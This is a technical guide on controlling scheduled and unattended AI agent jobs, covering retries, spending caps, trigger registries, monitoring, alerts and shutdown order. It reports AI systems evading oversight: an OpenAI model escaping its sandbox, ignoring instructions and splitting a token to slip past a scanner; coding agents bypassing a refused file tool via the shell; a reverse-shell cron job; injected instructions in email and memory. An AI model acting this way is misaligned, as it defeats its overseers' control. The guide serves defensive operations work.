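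Catch-up rules can also prevent a job from starting. In an example from Kubernetes, the controller is down from 08:29 to 10:21, so a job due every minute misses more than 100 starts. Without a deadline, Kubernetes logs an error and doesn't start the job. With a 200-second deadline, it counts only the three most recent misses and starts the job at 10:22.

### Retries

OpenClaw retries a one-time job that fails for a temporary reason, such as an overloaded model service, but disables the job after a permanent error. For recurring jobs, it waits longer after each consecutive failure: 30 seconds, then 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes and 60 minutes. If later delays stay at 60 minutes, a job due every minute would take more than five hours to reach the ten failures at which OpenClaw disables it. An outage could end in that time, and the ten failed runs would cost no more than $4 if each cost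 as much as a successful mailbox run.

Retries at different levels multiply. If the mail tool tries each request three times, the agent calls the tool three times, and the scheduler tries the run three times, one failing reply can produce 27 requests. Allowing retries at only one level is simpler. GitHub Agentic Workflows has no automatic retries, so each trigger produces exactly one run. OpenClaw doesn't retry failed work from its stream jobs, which respond to the output of a continuously running program, because repeating it may be unsafe.

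### Many jobs due at the same minute

The average number of active runs can be far below a brief peak. Suppose the company has 60 hourly jobs that take three minutes each. By Little's law, an average of 3 runs are active, but if all the jobs start on the hour, 60 are active for three minutes and none for the other 57.

To reduce the peak, OpenClaw spreads jobs scheduled for the top of the hour over up to five minutes, unless the owner asks for exact timing. If the 60 starts were spaced evenly over five minutes, 36 runs would be active at the peak. Claude Code delays most recurring jobs by up to half the time between runs, capped at 30 minutes. If the same 60 starts were spaced evenly over 30 minutes, 6 runs would be active at the peak. A job that runs every five minutes gets no delay, because a stored copy of its context would expire before the next run. Claude Code may also start one-time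 jobs set for the hour or half hour up to 90 seconds early.

Retries also need to be staggered. If sixty jobs hit a usage limit at nine o'clock and each waits exactly 30 seconds, they will hit it together again. Adding a random amount of time to each delay prevents this.

Staggering the start times doesn't change the number of runs or their cost, which is $24 an hour at $0.40 per run. Limiting the number of stored jobs doesn't control the amount of work either. A Claude Code session can hold 50 jobs, but if each runs hourly for three minutes, they need 150 minutes of work every hour, and the session can do only 60.

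### Jobs that create jobs

If each job creates two more, the first generation has two jobs, the second has four, and the tenth has 1,024. Including the original, that makes 2,047 jobs. If each runs once for $0.40, the total cost is about $819. If they all recur hourly, the company pays that amount every hour. With a new generation every hour, the company could reach 2,047 jobs within ten hours.

Limits on each job don't prevent this, because every job in the example complies with a cap of one active run and two new jobs. The whole family needs a cap as well. To enforce it, the scheduler can give every job the identifier of the original and keep one count for all its descendants. Before accepting a new job, the scheduler checks and increases that count in a single operation, so that two jobs can't both take the last place.

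The family count should include jobs that have finished. Otherwise, a job could create one successor and delete itself, and each successor could do the same indefinitely, with only one job existing at a time. A shared expiry date and a shared budget stop such a chain even if it stays within the limit on the number of jobs.

Hermes takes the simplest approach and removes the scheduling tools from scheduled runs. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a run assign work to one other agent by default. GitHub explains that without a limit, one workflow could start three agents, each of which starts three more. The default keeps the number of agents started at each step from growing, but the chain can still continue, as happened with the two agents that kept answering each other for nine days.

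OpenClaw limits active sub-agents per session, so the total can grow with each level of sub-agents. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a session can run eight ordinary sub-agents at once by default, and a sub-agent that starts others can run eight of its own. If the settings permit two levels, up to 8 + 64 = 72 sub-agents can be active, and a third level would add 512. OpenClaw's separate Swarm feature comes closer to an overall cap. It allows 32 active agents per group by default and also limits the group's total.

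### The layered limits in two products

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines several limits, because each one misses something.

| What GitHub limits | Default | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one scheduled workflow at once | 1 | Runs can follow one another without a break |
| Agent jobs at once for each AI engine | 1 across all workflows | A busy workflow can hold up the others |
| Runs started by one person | No limit unless the author sets one | People with write access or higher are exempt |
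| The agent's working time | 20 minutes | Other parts of the run can take 6 hours |
| Other workflows a run may start | 1 | A chain can continue |
| Events caused by the workflow's own bot account | They start no event-triggered workflows | Changes made with a personal access token can |

The author can limit each person to between one and ten runs in a window of up to three hours. This protects against an outsider who posts dozens of comments to start an agent, but ten accounts together get ten times the limit. By default, the limit doesn't apply to a colleague with write access whose script has gone wrong. To include everyone, the author has to remove the exemptions.

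The rule about the bot account prevents a workflow from starting itself by posting a comment. It also prevents automatic tests from running on the agent's pull requests, so GitHub explains how to restore those tests with a personal access token. Anyone who does that should check that the events the token restores can't start the agent again.

GitHub's *Concurrency Control* describes a limit shared by workflows that use the same engine. A newer scheduled run doesn't cancel one already in progress, but GitHub's normal queue holds only one waiting run. If the engine's group uses that queue and three workflows are due together, one would run, one would wait, and GitHub would cancel the other. Giving each workflow its own group avoids the cancellation but removes the shared limit.

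OpenClaw uses separate queues, called lanes, for different kinds of work. The main lane handles incoming conversations. By default, it allows eight at once, or four per available processor if that is more, so a computer with 16 processors could handle 64 conversations at once.

Scheduled work in OpenClaw has its own capacity limit, shared by timed jobs, manual starts, catch-up runs and scripts, according to the *v2026.8.1* release notes. Waiting work starts when there is room. But *Configuration* lists the seven settings that the scheduler's section accepts, and none of them sets this limit. An owner who copies `cron.maxConcurrentRuns` from an older guide will not get the cap they expect. Spacing out the schedules is a more dependable way to reduce overlap.

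### Limits on money, tokens and outward actions

A concurrency cap of one would not stop the mailbox job from running too often if a mistake made each two-minute run start the next as soon as it finished. The job would do a normal month's work in a day, making 720 runs without any two overlapping. Those runs would cost $288 and, if there were enough messages, send 3,600 replies. A minimum interval helps only a little. Docker's scheduling tool sets a one-minute minimum for recurring schedules, which still allows 1,440 runs a day.

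A limit on spending needs a maximum number of runs and a maximum cost for each. If the company allows 30 mailbox runs a day (24 scheduled runs and six retries) and stops any run at $0.50, the job can't spend more than $15 a day. The company approved only $12, so it also needs a daily spending limit.

If several jobs share a budget, the software should reserve the most each run could cost before it starts, then return whatever the run doesn't spend. Suppose the jobs have spent $11 of a $12 budget and five runs try to start together, each costing up to $0.50. If the software checked only the amount already spent, it would let all five start, and the total could reach $13.50. If it reserved $0.50 for each run, only two of the five could start.

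Limiting turns, the number of times the program calls the model during a run, indirectly limits tokens. GitHub offers a turn limit for workflows that use Claude. Each call normally includes the earlier conversation, so token use grows faster than the number of turns. If a run starts with 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, ten turns process 190,000 input tokens and twenty process 580,000. Cached text may cost less, but the company still needs a token limit as well.

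GitHub leaves budgets for AI use to the model provider, where a company can set a limit for an API key or a project. The company should give the mailbox job its own key, since a runaway job on a shared key could use up the budget for every other job. GitHub charges separately for its workflows' computer time, which has its own spending limit. Neither limit covers what the agent buys elsewhere, so the operator of the DN42 agent would have needed a limit on the AWS account.

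Caps on spending and tokens don't limit the number of messages an agent sends. An agent with shell access can write a short script that emails a thousand customers, and the model calls may cost no more than a normal run. The program that sends the mail therefore has to count the messages, whichever run, sub-agent or script they come from. The mailbox job usually sends 5 replies per run and 120 a day, so the company might cap it at 10 and 150.

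A limit of two replies a day to the same customer would catch a different mistake. If a customer has an automatic out-of-office message, the agent might answer it every hour and get another one each time. The action key wouldn't prevent this, because each automatic message has a new identifier. The limit would send the third reply to staff instead of the customer.

These caps also slow recovery. After a 62-hour outage, about 310 customer messages would be waiting. With replies capped at 150 a day and 120 new messages arriving daily, the agent would clear only 30 of the old ones each day and need more than ten days to catch up. Staff could answer some themselves, or someone with authority to approve the job could raise the cap for a day or two.

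## Registering every trigger and finding the unregistered ones

An expiry date or a spending cap works only on a job that somebody knows about. Suppose a developer at the invented company adds a line to a server's crontab, a file of commands that the server runs on a schedule, to start a coding agent that tidies a shared folder every night. The job has no recorded owner, approval or end date, and it doesn't appear in the list kept by the mailbox job's scheduler. To keep track of such jobs, the company needs a trigger registry, a complete list of the triggers that can start agents, with an owner, purpose, permissions and expiry date for each.

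### A complete entry

The approval request for the mailbox job already contains much of what the registry needs. The registry adds facts that change later, such as who owns the job now and when it last ran. On the afternoon of 7 October 2026, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the mailbox job | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `support-mailbox-01` | The registry |
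| Owner | The support manager, by name, with a named deputy | The approver |
| Purpose | Answer routine support mail and leave refunds to staff | The owner |
| Instruction version | Version 4, with its hash | The scheduler |
| Trigger | `0 * * * *`, on the company's own server | The scheduler |
| Permissions | Read the support mailbox and refund policy, and queue replies and refunds; at most $12 a day | The approved definition |
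| Approval | Operations manager, 5 October 2026, for version 4; staff decide every refund | The approver |
| Expiry | 19 October 2026, 09:00 | The approver |
| Last run | 7 October 2026, 14:00, finished without error | The scheduler |
| Next run | 7 October 2026, 15:00 | The scheduler |
| Parent job | None, because a person created it | The scheduler |

The purpose should be specific enough for a stranger to judge whether it still applies. If a run of another job had created this one, the last field would name that parent job, so anyone who stopped the parent could also find the jobs it had created.

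Schedulers may not record who is responsible for a job. OpenClaw's short job summary identifies the agent that will run the job, but not the person responsible for it. Some older OpenClaw jobs also lack a record of the account that created them. OpenClaw's repair tool fills in the account only if the stored identity proves it, and doesn't infer it from where the job sends its results. An administrator has to resolve the remaining cases. The company shouldn't infer who is responsible from who receives a report either, since the recipient may never have asked for it.

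The registry also needs to keep its own totals of runs, failures and costs. OpenClaw keeps run history for seven days, so somebody renewing the mailbox job after two weeks would see only the second week's runs. It keeps at most 2,000 records of each kind per job, which a job running every minute would reach in about 33 hours.

### A list of jobs and a check before each run

A job gets onto a scheduler's list when somebody creates it, so its presence there doesn't show that anyone approved it. A registry can control which jobs run if software checks for a current entry before each run and won't start the job without one. When the entry lapses, the next run doesn't start.

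*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes the same distinction in registries of agent versions. It finds that current products, including those from Amazon and Microsoft, record an agent's status but rely on other software to connect that status to test results. People can therefore publish an agent without testing it, or keep a published one in use indefinitely without retesting it. An old version can also remain published after a newer one replaces it. If that happened with the mailbox job, one version could promise customers 30 days for a refund while the other promised 14. The entry for a replacement should therefore name the job it replaces, and approving the new job should end the old one.

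*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes this kind of check for tools. Before an agent can use a newly discovered tool, a privileged part of the system has to assign the tool's permissions and audit rules. If it's unclear whether a use is allowed, the system refuses it.

Enforcing trigger registration requires a checkpoint that every run must pass, and cron doesn't check a registry before it starts a program. But every agent needs access to a model, so a small launcher program could hold the model and mail credentials and issue short-lived credentials only to runs with a current registry entry. An unregistered agent might still start, but it would fail at its first model call. The launcher wouldn't stop an ordinary script, which needs no model, or an agent that had its own copy of a model key.

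Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, judge such checks by three criteria from a 1972 report on computer security. A program must not be able to bypass the check or tamper with it, and the check must be simple enough for people to verify. They tested the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approval prompts. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

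A gate on an agent's scheduling tool has the same weakness if the agent can run the `crontab` command in a shell. All three agents could also edit their own settings files in the mode that skips prompts. The registry should therefore be on a system that the agents' accounts can't write to.

OpenClaw creates a job, already enabled, once the user confirms it in conversation. It doesn't store jobs in a disabled state while they wait for approval, because nothing supervises a disabled job. If the approval never comes, the job stays out of the default list and never runs or reports a problem. A registry can also avoid this problem by keeping the request as a pending entry with a deadline and a reminder, and sending the job to the scheduler only after approval.

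### Where triggers can live

A single vendor's jobs can be spread over several lists. Anthropic lists cloud jobs in the user's online account, whether the user created them on the web, in the desktop app or from the command line, but that list omits desktop and session jobs. A company that also runs Hermes and OpenClaw has a separate list for each. OpenClaw's list command leaves out disabled jobs unless the user adds `--all`. In August 2026, OpenClaw described a separate record of background work, including sub-agents and command-line operations, but it only shows work that has already started.

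An agent with shell access can leave triggers outside all these lists. OpenClaw's manual explains how to start the agent safely from the system's cron or from systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers. The table shows where to look on a Linux server and in the services connected to it.

| Place | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Agent products | A disabled job that someone could turn back on | Every product's full list, for every account |
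| System schedulers | A nightly `claude -p` command | Each user's crontab, `/etc/crontab`, `/etc/cron.d`, systemd timers and one-time `at` jobs |
| Services | A program that restarts an agent whenever it stops | systemd services for the system and for each user |
| Start-up files | A command that runs when somebody logs in | Shell profiles, and the agent's settings and hooks |
| Running processes | A script that checks a file forever | The process table |
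| Webhooks | A web address that starts a run | The product's settings, and the services that call the address |
| Code repositories | A workflow that starts on each pull request | Workflow files in every repository |
| Saved sessions | A job that returns when somebody resumes the session | The agent's stored sessions |

Hooks are commands that an agent's software runs at set moments, such as the start of a session. A routine request by Shapira and colleagues produced scripts that ran endlessly. No scheduler started these scripts, so they would appear only in the process table.

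Webhooks are hard to trace because the system that calls them is outside the company's Anthropic account. The account's job list includes the job but may not show which alerting tool or deployment script holds its token and triggers it.

### What coding agents leave running

Li and colleagues compared agents with operating systems, which have had decades to develop ways of tracking and ending programs. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for counterparts in agents. Only 11 worked in essentially the same way. Another 26 existed but had unreliable protection, 14 worked differently, and 65 were missing.

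The 26 included background tasks, scheduled jobs, loops and watchers. Li and colleagues conclude that these long-lived processes have "no unified registry or teardown", meaning no single list of them and no common way to end them. They based this conclusion on analysis of documentation and design rather than an experiment, as they did for 84 of the 116 verdicts. It is consistent with the separate lists in the products described above, though a company could build its own registry across them.

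A related experiment tested whether the three coding agents could stop their own background tasks. The researchers ran each agent five times in an isolated container and replaced the model with a script that made the tool calls, so the results reflect the software, not a model's choices.

| Program | How it handles a background task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Stops a task by its identifier | It reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running |
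| Codex CLI | Sends Ctrl-C to the task's terminal | The process stopped |
| Gemini CLI | Lists tasks but has no tool to stop them | The identifier referred to the shell that launched the command, not to the command's own process |

Claude Code's result is especially important for a registry because, after the failed stop, the task was missing from the list while its process was still running. Anyone who checked only the list would think the task had ended. Claude Code and Gemini CLI left background processes behind, while Codex CLI cleaned up at least some of its own. The tests covered one version of each program, run without its interactive interface. Li and colleagues have told the vendors about the failed stop, so later versions may behave differently.

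They also resumed a Claude Code session that held a scheduled job. The job came back, as documented, but the session's permission mode did not. They watched the job for 200 seconds without the interactive interface, and it didn't start. A saved session can therefore hold a job that appears inactive but may later run with different permissions than its approver expected. The registry entry should record the permission mode as well as the tools.

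A search for what is still running should cover the computer's whole process table, not just the agent's own list or the processes still attached to an agent. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists the background tasks it has tracked, so a process it never recorded wouldn't appear. *MemMux* (2026) presents a tool that can flag a process that has escaped from its task and now runs outside every task, but only if the tool saw the process under a task before it escaped.

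### Tracing a job to the request that created it

Finding a line in a crontab doesn't show why it is there. The same line may be legitimate if the developer asked for it and dangerous if an email misled the agent into writing it. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, present a Linux tool that can connect a later run to the exchange with the model that led to it. The tool uses eBPF, a way to run small monitoring programs inside the operating system's kernel, so it needs no changes to the agent's code. For a cron job, it works as follows:

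1. It reads the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the replies after decryption. Each new, independent prompt gets a numbered label.
2. When the agent's process starts another process, the new process inherits the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the tool attaches the label to the file.
3. When cron later opens the crontab and runs the script, the label passes from those files to the processes that use them.
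4. If the script connects to the network, the tool records the connection under the same label.

The link still works if the job starts hours later, because it depends on the files rather than on timing. An earlier tool, AgentSight, follows only processes descended from the agent and uses timing to match their actions to the model's output. Cron is not a descendant of the agent, so AgentSight would miss this link.

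In one test, an agent installed an hourly cron job that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere control the computer. AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and linked the shell and its network connection to the original request. In another test, an agent wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md that turned an ordinary question into a request to run a command. A separate session later loaded the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions using 126 log entries.

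The tool succeeded in both demonstrations, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often it misses a link or creates a false one, and they list a direct comparison with other tools on such attacks as future work. Cron could cause false links. If its process picks up a label when it reads a crontab, unrelated jobs that it starts afterwards might inherit the label.

AgentLoupe increased average completion time by 4.5% when an agent read a code repository, 8.0% when it wrote code and 7.7% when it compiled a program. Each figure is based on five runs. At 8%, a two-minute mailbox run would take about ten seconds longer, which hardly matters for an hourly job. More importantly, the tool has to be running when the agent writes the entry, so it can't be used to explain a crontab line that was already there. It also has to run inside the computer it monitors, so the company couldn't use it for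 jobs on a vendor's servers.

### Comparing the registry with what exists

Reconciliation means comparing the registry with the triggers that actually exist. The company can do it in five steps:

1. List every server, laptop, cloud account and repository where an agent can create or start a job.
2. Use an ordinary script with administrator access to collect the triggers from each place.
3. Match each trigger to a registry entry, then compare the schedule, instruction hash, account and permissions.
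4. Find an owner for every unregistered or orphaned job, or disable it.
5. Repeat the search every day, and also when an owner leaves or someone installs a new agent product.

An agent's report is a poor substitute for the second step. In their experiments, Li and colleagues saw a tool print "deleted" for a command that the agent's software had refused to run. They judged results by the state of the container instead.

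Many scheduled tasks on a server have nothing to do with agents, such as those that archive old logs. By default, an agent acts as the user who started it, so a crontab line it writes looks like one the user wrote. Giving agents their own operating-system account makes their files and processes easier to find. The launcher can also include the registry identifier in each run's command line, so a search can match the process to its entry.

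The comparison has to work in both directions, because a missing trigger can be as important as an unexpected one.

| Result | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger has no entry | An agent created it, or somebody skipped approval | Approve it as a new job or disable it |
| An entry has no trigger | The job expired, or somebody rebuilt the server | Close the entry, or restore the job if the company still needs it |
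| The trigger and the entry differ | Somebody edited the job after its approval | Pause the job and review the change |
| They match, but the owner has left | Nobody transferred the job | Approve it under a new owner or disable it |

The last row describes an orphaned job, one that still runs although its purpose has ended or its owner has left. Registration alone doesn't prevent this, so the script should check each job's owner against a current staff list. The script can't detect whether a job's purpose has ended, so the person renewing the job should judge that.

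The company could ask the developers who use the server about the folder-tidying job and give them two working days to reply. A job that can send messages, make payments or delete files should stay paused during that time. This agent can delete files, so the company should pause it as soon as it has checked that no other job depends on the result.

If nobody claims the job, the company should disable it before deleting it and keep a copy of the crontab line and any script. A disabled job still needs a registry entry because somebody could turn it back on or, in OpenClaw, start it by hand while it is disabled. To close the entry, the company should cancel the agent's outstanding tool calls, revoke its access tokens and save a final record, as Sharma and Shah advise for ending an agent. If it can't cancel a call, it should note in that record what someone still has to fix.

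If each search finds every unregistered job, the interval between searches limits how long such a job can run, much as an expiry term would. An unregistered copy of the hourly mailbox job could run 168 times between weekly searches, but only 24 times between daily ones. The script does most of the searching, so a daily search should take staff little time unless it finds something.

### Triggers that the search misses

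A job can start, finish and delete itself between two searches, so even frequent checks miss some activity. When Li and colleagues repeatedly sampled the process table, they missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes. A continuous log of changes to crontabs and service files would catch some of these jobs, but not a background process that leaves no such file.

Triggers on outside services are harder to find. An employee might connect the support mailbox to a scheduled task in a personal ChatGPT account, which a search of the company's server wouldn't reveal. The company can check the mail provider's list of apps with access to the mailbox, if one is available, and the charges for each key on the model provider's bill. If the mailbox job's key should cost $9.60 a day but the bill shows $14.40, the difference is enough for twelve more runs. The personal ChatGPT account wouldn't appear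 on that bill, so the company needs to check the mailbox permissions too.

An instruction in memory needs no trigger of its own. A note such as "when a customer asks about delivery, send a copy to this address" can take effect during a registered run or a live conversation. Li and colleagues found that, in all three programs, text an agent saved in a memory file came back as input in its next session. A note in the user's general memory file was loaded in every project. Deleting the file didn't remove the copy in the session's transcript.

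The daily search can compare the hashes of memory and instruction files with those of the approved versions. This works well for the mailbox job, because only staff can change its policy file. If an assistant updates its notes every day, the hash will change each time, and somebody has to check whether the new notes contain instructions for the agent to act.

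## Watching unattended runs, stopping them and testing the controls

A registry entry shows that the mailbox job exists and who owns it, but not what the agent did overnight. To find that out, the company needs records kept by software outside the agent. It also needs a way to alert someone when those records look wrong.

### What to record

ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Paul Cragg, technology chief of the security firm NormCyber, who advises companies never to use an agent's own account as their record of what it did. He recommends logging every action at the system level, in a store the agent can't alter, and checking results against that log. For the mailbox job, a day's record might look like this:

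| Record | Software that makes it | Normal day | What needs attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | The scheduler | 24 due, 24 finished | A run that started and never finished |
| Outward actions | The program that sends mail | 114 replies sent, 6 refunds queued for staff | More replies than the agent recorded |
| Refused actions | The runtime | None or one | Several attempts at the same action |
| Spending | The model provider | $9.60 | A total close to the $12 limit |
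| Quiet runs | The scheduler | 4 runs with no new mail | A quiet run while mail was waiting |

Repeated refusals can mean that the job lacks a permission it needs, or that the agent is trying to get around the refusal. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a record of what it has blocked during a session, so it can recognise the same attempt in a different form.

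A scheduler's summary can hide failures. OpenClaw records separately whether a job executed and whether the whole run, including delivery, was completed. A run whose report never reached the owner can appear as "OK · Error". The status filter uses only the execution result, so a search for failed runs misses it. According to OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting*, a run can also finish as "ok" after a shell command fails, with only a warning in its diagnostics.

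The company should copy these records to another system promptly. By default, OpenClaw removes the session entries of isolated runs after 24 hours, so somebody who investigates on Monday may find little detail about a run from Friday evening.

A company can keep logs and still miss a problem. Zack Korman, head of the security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs" but did not catch its agents' recent break-ins, including one at Hugging Face in July. Korman has an interest in the argument because he sells security software, but a company can test for itself whether it would catch such behaviour.

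### Reports that the owner never sees

Many products hide quiet runs by default. In July 2026, OpenClaw ran heartbeats but sent their results to an outside chat only if the owner chose a destination. Even then, it dropped any reply that began or ended with the code word for "nothing needs attention" if the rest was 300 characters or fewer. A reply with the code word could therefore be dropped even if it also said "Two refunds failed because I could not reach the payment service." The chat history also hid the heartbeat's prompt and its bare acknowledgements, although the underlying transcript could still contain them.

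Heartbeats have since become ordinary jobs, but the agent can still silence its own report. If a text-only announcement from an isolated job ends with the current code word, OpenClaw suppresses the whole text, including any warning before it, but records the reason in the run history. Hermes has a similar rule. According to *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), Hermes suppresses delivery whenever a scheduled job's response contains the marker for silence.

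Under these rules, the model that may have made a mistake also controls whether the owner hears about it. An email could contain an instruction to end the report with the code word. A silent run can also change the agent's later answers, as *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* showed using false posts.

Announcing every result would mean 720 messages in thirty days, so a daily digest is a reasonable compromise. Ordinary code can write it from the day's records and send it at eight every morning, even when nothing has happened, so a missing digest is a warning. A few events shouldn't wait for the digest, such as a refused payment, a new destination for mail or spending that reaches its limit. The company should list these in advance and have the software send the alerts, so that the agent doesn't decide whether to send them.

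### An alarm for a run that does not report

The mailbox job needs a separate missing-run alarm, like the one for the refund check. The alarm needs the job's schedule, and the launcher sends it a short message when each run starts and another when it ends. If either message is late, the alarm alerts a person. Sentry's *Troubleshooting*, part of the manual for a commercial monitoring service, distinguishes missed, timed-out and failed check-ins. The distinction helps the person who responds, because a stopped scheduler and a stuck run need different repairs.

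The delay before the alarm has to allow for normal lateness. If the mailbox runs start on time and take two minutes, an alarm at ten past the hour is reasonable. On a scheduler that can start an hourly job thirty minutes late, the same alarm would often go off for runs that were merely late.

Raising an alarm only after two end messages in a row go missing greatly reduces false alarms, though it means learning about a real failure in an hourly job an hour later. Suppose 1% of end messages get lost for harmless reasons, independently of one another. In a month of 720 hourly runs, an alarm after one missing message would go off falsely about seven times. Requiring two in a row reduces that to about 0.07, or once in 14 months. A company with 60 such jobs would get about four false alarms a month instead of 430. A network fault can lose several messages together, so the real improvement will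 be smaller.

Messages at the start and end of a run don't show what happens in between. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a periodic signal with a counter that the agent's program increases whenever the work advances. The program should send this signal from its main work loop, because a separate background thread could keep sending it after the work has frozen. The signal may also include a code for what the program is waiting for, such as a model's response or input from a person. If the mailbox run stalled on an approval prompt overnight, the code would show that it was waiting for a person.

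For the mailbox job, the progress counter should increase when the agent finishes handling a message. If every tool call increased it, an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls would appear to be working well.

The alarm can fail too. Sentry deactivates all of a customer's monitors at the start of a billing period if the customer's budget doesn't cover them. It also marks a monitor as broken after 14 days in which every check-in was missed, late or failed, and can later mute that monitor. A company that relies on these monitors should therefore occasionally skip a check-in on purpose to see whether anyone gets a message.

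### Who receives an alert

The alert has to reach somebody who can stop the job. Sentry emails the monitor's owner, or every member of the team that owns it. If a monitor has no owner, everyone on the project gets the email, so at least someone is still alerted when an employee leaves. The mailbox job's registry entry names an owner and a deputy, and both should receive urgent alerts.

By default, OpenClaw sends an alert after two consecutive execution failures if the job has a destination for it. A job without one sends no alert unless the owner has set up failure alerts. Repeated failures with the same cause count as one incident and don't produce further alerts, so an owner who misses the first alert may not get a reminder. The notice that OpenClaw has disabled the job comes only after ten consecutive failures.

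Counting consecutive failures also misses some unreliable jobs. An hourly job that fails every second run never fails twice in a row, so it could fail 12 times a day without causing an alert. A daily limit, such as three failures in 24 runs, would catch it.

If someone created a job from a conversation and its alerts go to a chat, OpenClaw may ask the agent in that conversation to repair the job before alerting the owner. The agent may correct a helper script or an instructions file that the job follows, then leave a one-line note. This can save the owner trouble, but it also changes later runs without a new approval. A hash that covers those files would stop the job until someone had reviewed the repair. An owner who wants a person to respond first can send alerts to a web address instead of a chat, because OpenClaw then doesn't ask an agent for a repair.

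### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

Checking each action separately can miss harm that develops over a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that employees were testing internally. The model worked for very long periods without a person approving each step, although it was not a scheduled job.

In one test, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and told it to post the results only to Slack. The public project's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions instead of OpenAI's, spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their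 own entries.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them at runtime, so the complete token never appeared in what the scanner checked. It told the user in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so anyone reading the whole sequence could have understood what it was doing.

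OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what a session had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

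OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that all those they missed were low severity. It doesn't give the number of trials, the detection rate or the false alarm rate, and it notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat the bad action in a replay. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

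One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill in its environment. It timed out before it took effect, but the same command could do real damage on a company's server. An owner should classify a missed action by the harm it could have caused.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, provides some further evidence for monitoring sequences. It cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. Such early warnings are useful only if the monitor can hold the next action.

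The mailbox agent's runs last about two minutes, so a mistake that builds up slowly would be spread across many runs. For example, the agent could send one extra copy to an outsider in each run, and no single run would look unusual. A monitor for this job should therefore compare the day's runs with one another. A pause also does more harm when nobody is present. If a false alarm paused the job at three in the morning and staff arrived at eight, about 25 replies would be late.

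### Why one switch is not enough

*The Law of Stop* points out that an agent's access usually runs through several programs, including the one that drives the model, the connectors for its tools and the services they reach. Each may have its own off switch. The table shows what can continue after somebody uses one of these switches.

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Detach from a background Claude Code session | The user's connection to it | A self-paced loop |
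| Set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` | Scheduled jobs in Claude Code sessions | Cloud jobs, desktop jobs and GitHub workflows |
| Set `cron.enabled: false` in OpenClaw | Automatic runs by OpenClaw's scheduler | Agents that the system's own cron starts |
| Close the program that requested an OpenClaw run | That program | The run, inside the Gateway |
| Reach the `stop-after` deadline on GitHub | New runs of that workflow | Runs already in progress |

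Anthropic explains that pressing Esc before detaching does stop the loop.

OpenClaw has a second off switch, an environment variable on the computer that runs the Gateway. Either switch disables the scheduler, so scheduled jobs won't resume after an incident until an administrator has cleared both.

GitHub has a broader control that disables every agentic workflow in a repository. Only administrators and maintainers can use it, and it is part of a maintenance workflow that GitHub creates only when another workflow needs it. A team can also turn maintenance off or leave out this control. The company should check in advance that the control exists, and should cancel current runs separately.

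Asking the agent to stop is the weakest method. *The Law of Stop* concludes that instructions and training can't reliably enforce a person's authority to stop an agent. It also describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. The stop control therefore needs to verify who is using it, and it should work without the agent's cooperation.

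### The order of a shutdown

For an ordinary fault, such as a run of wrong refund promises, the company should work in this order:

1. **Disable the triggers.** This includes schedules, webhooks, services that restart the agent, and anything that starts when the agent stops.
2. **Stop the active runs.** Cancel waiting runs and sub-agents as well.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** Cover the mail account, the model key and any tokens that sub-agents received.
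4. **Remove what remains.** End leftover processes, then delete or replace poisoned notes, skills and settings.
5. **Restart from a reviewed definition.** Treat the job as a new one that needs approval.

Disabling triggers comes first because stopping one run can start another. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which discusses shutdown during tests of AI agents, gives the example of a task that starts when an agent's regular signal disappears. Somebody has to disable that task before stopping the agent. The company would create the same problem if it connected its missing-run alarm to a repair agent. Similarly, if a team stops the mailbox run at 14:59 but leaves the schedule on, a new run will start a minute later.

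Stopping runs before revoking their credentials gives each one a chance to record what it has done. If the mail password is revoked first, a run may keep calling the model even though it can't finish its work, and the failures may produce a repair request. A run that doesn't stop when requested has to be forced to stop. For agents started by the system's cron, OpenClaw recommends a command that signals the program to stop after ten minutes and kills it a minute later if it is still running.

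An attack can justify revoking credentials first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents with hidden malicious instructions that somebody can activate later. Its response starts with revoking credentials, blocking outgoing network traffic and making shared storage read-only, because these steps limit the harm even when nobody knows where the trigger is. If the mailbox agent is sending customer data to an outsider, the company should cut off its access immediately, even if that leaves some replies half-finished.

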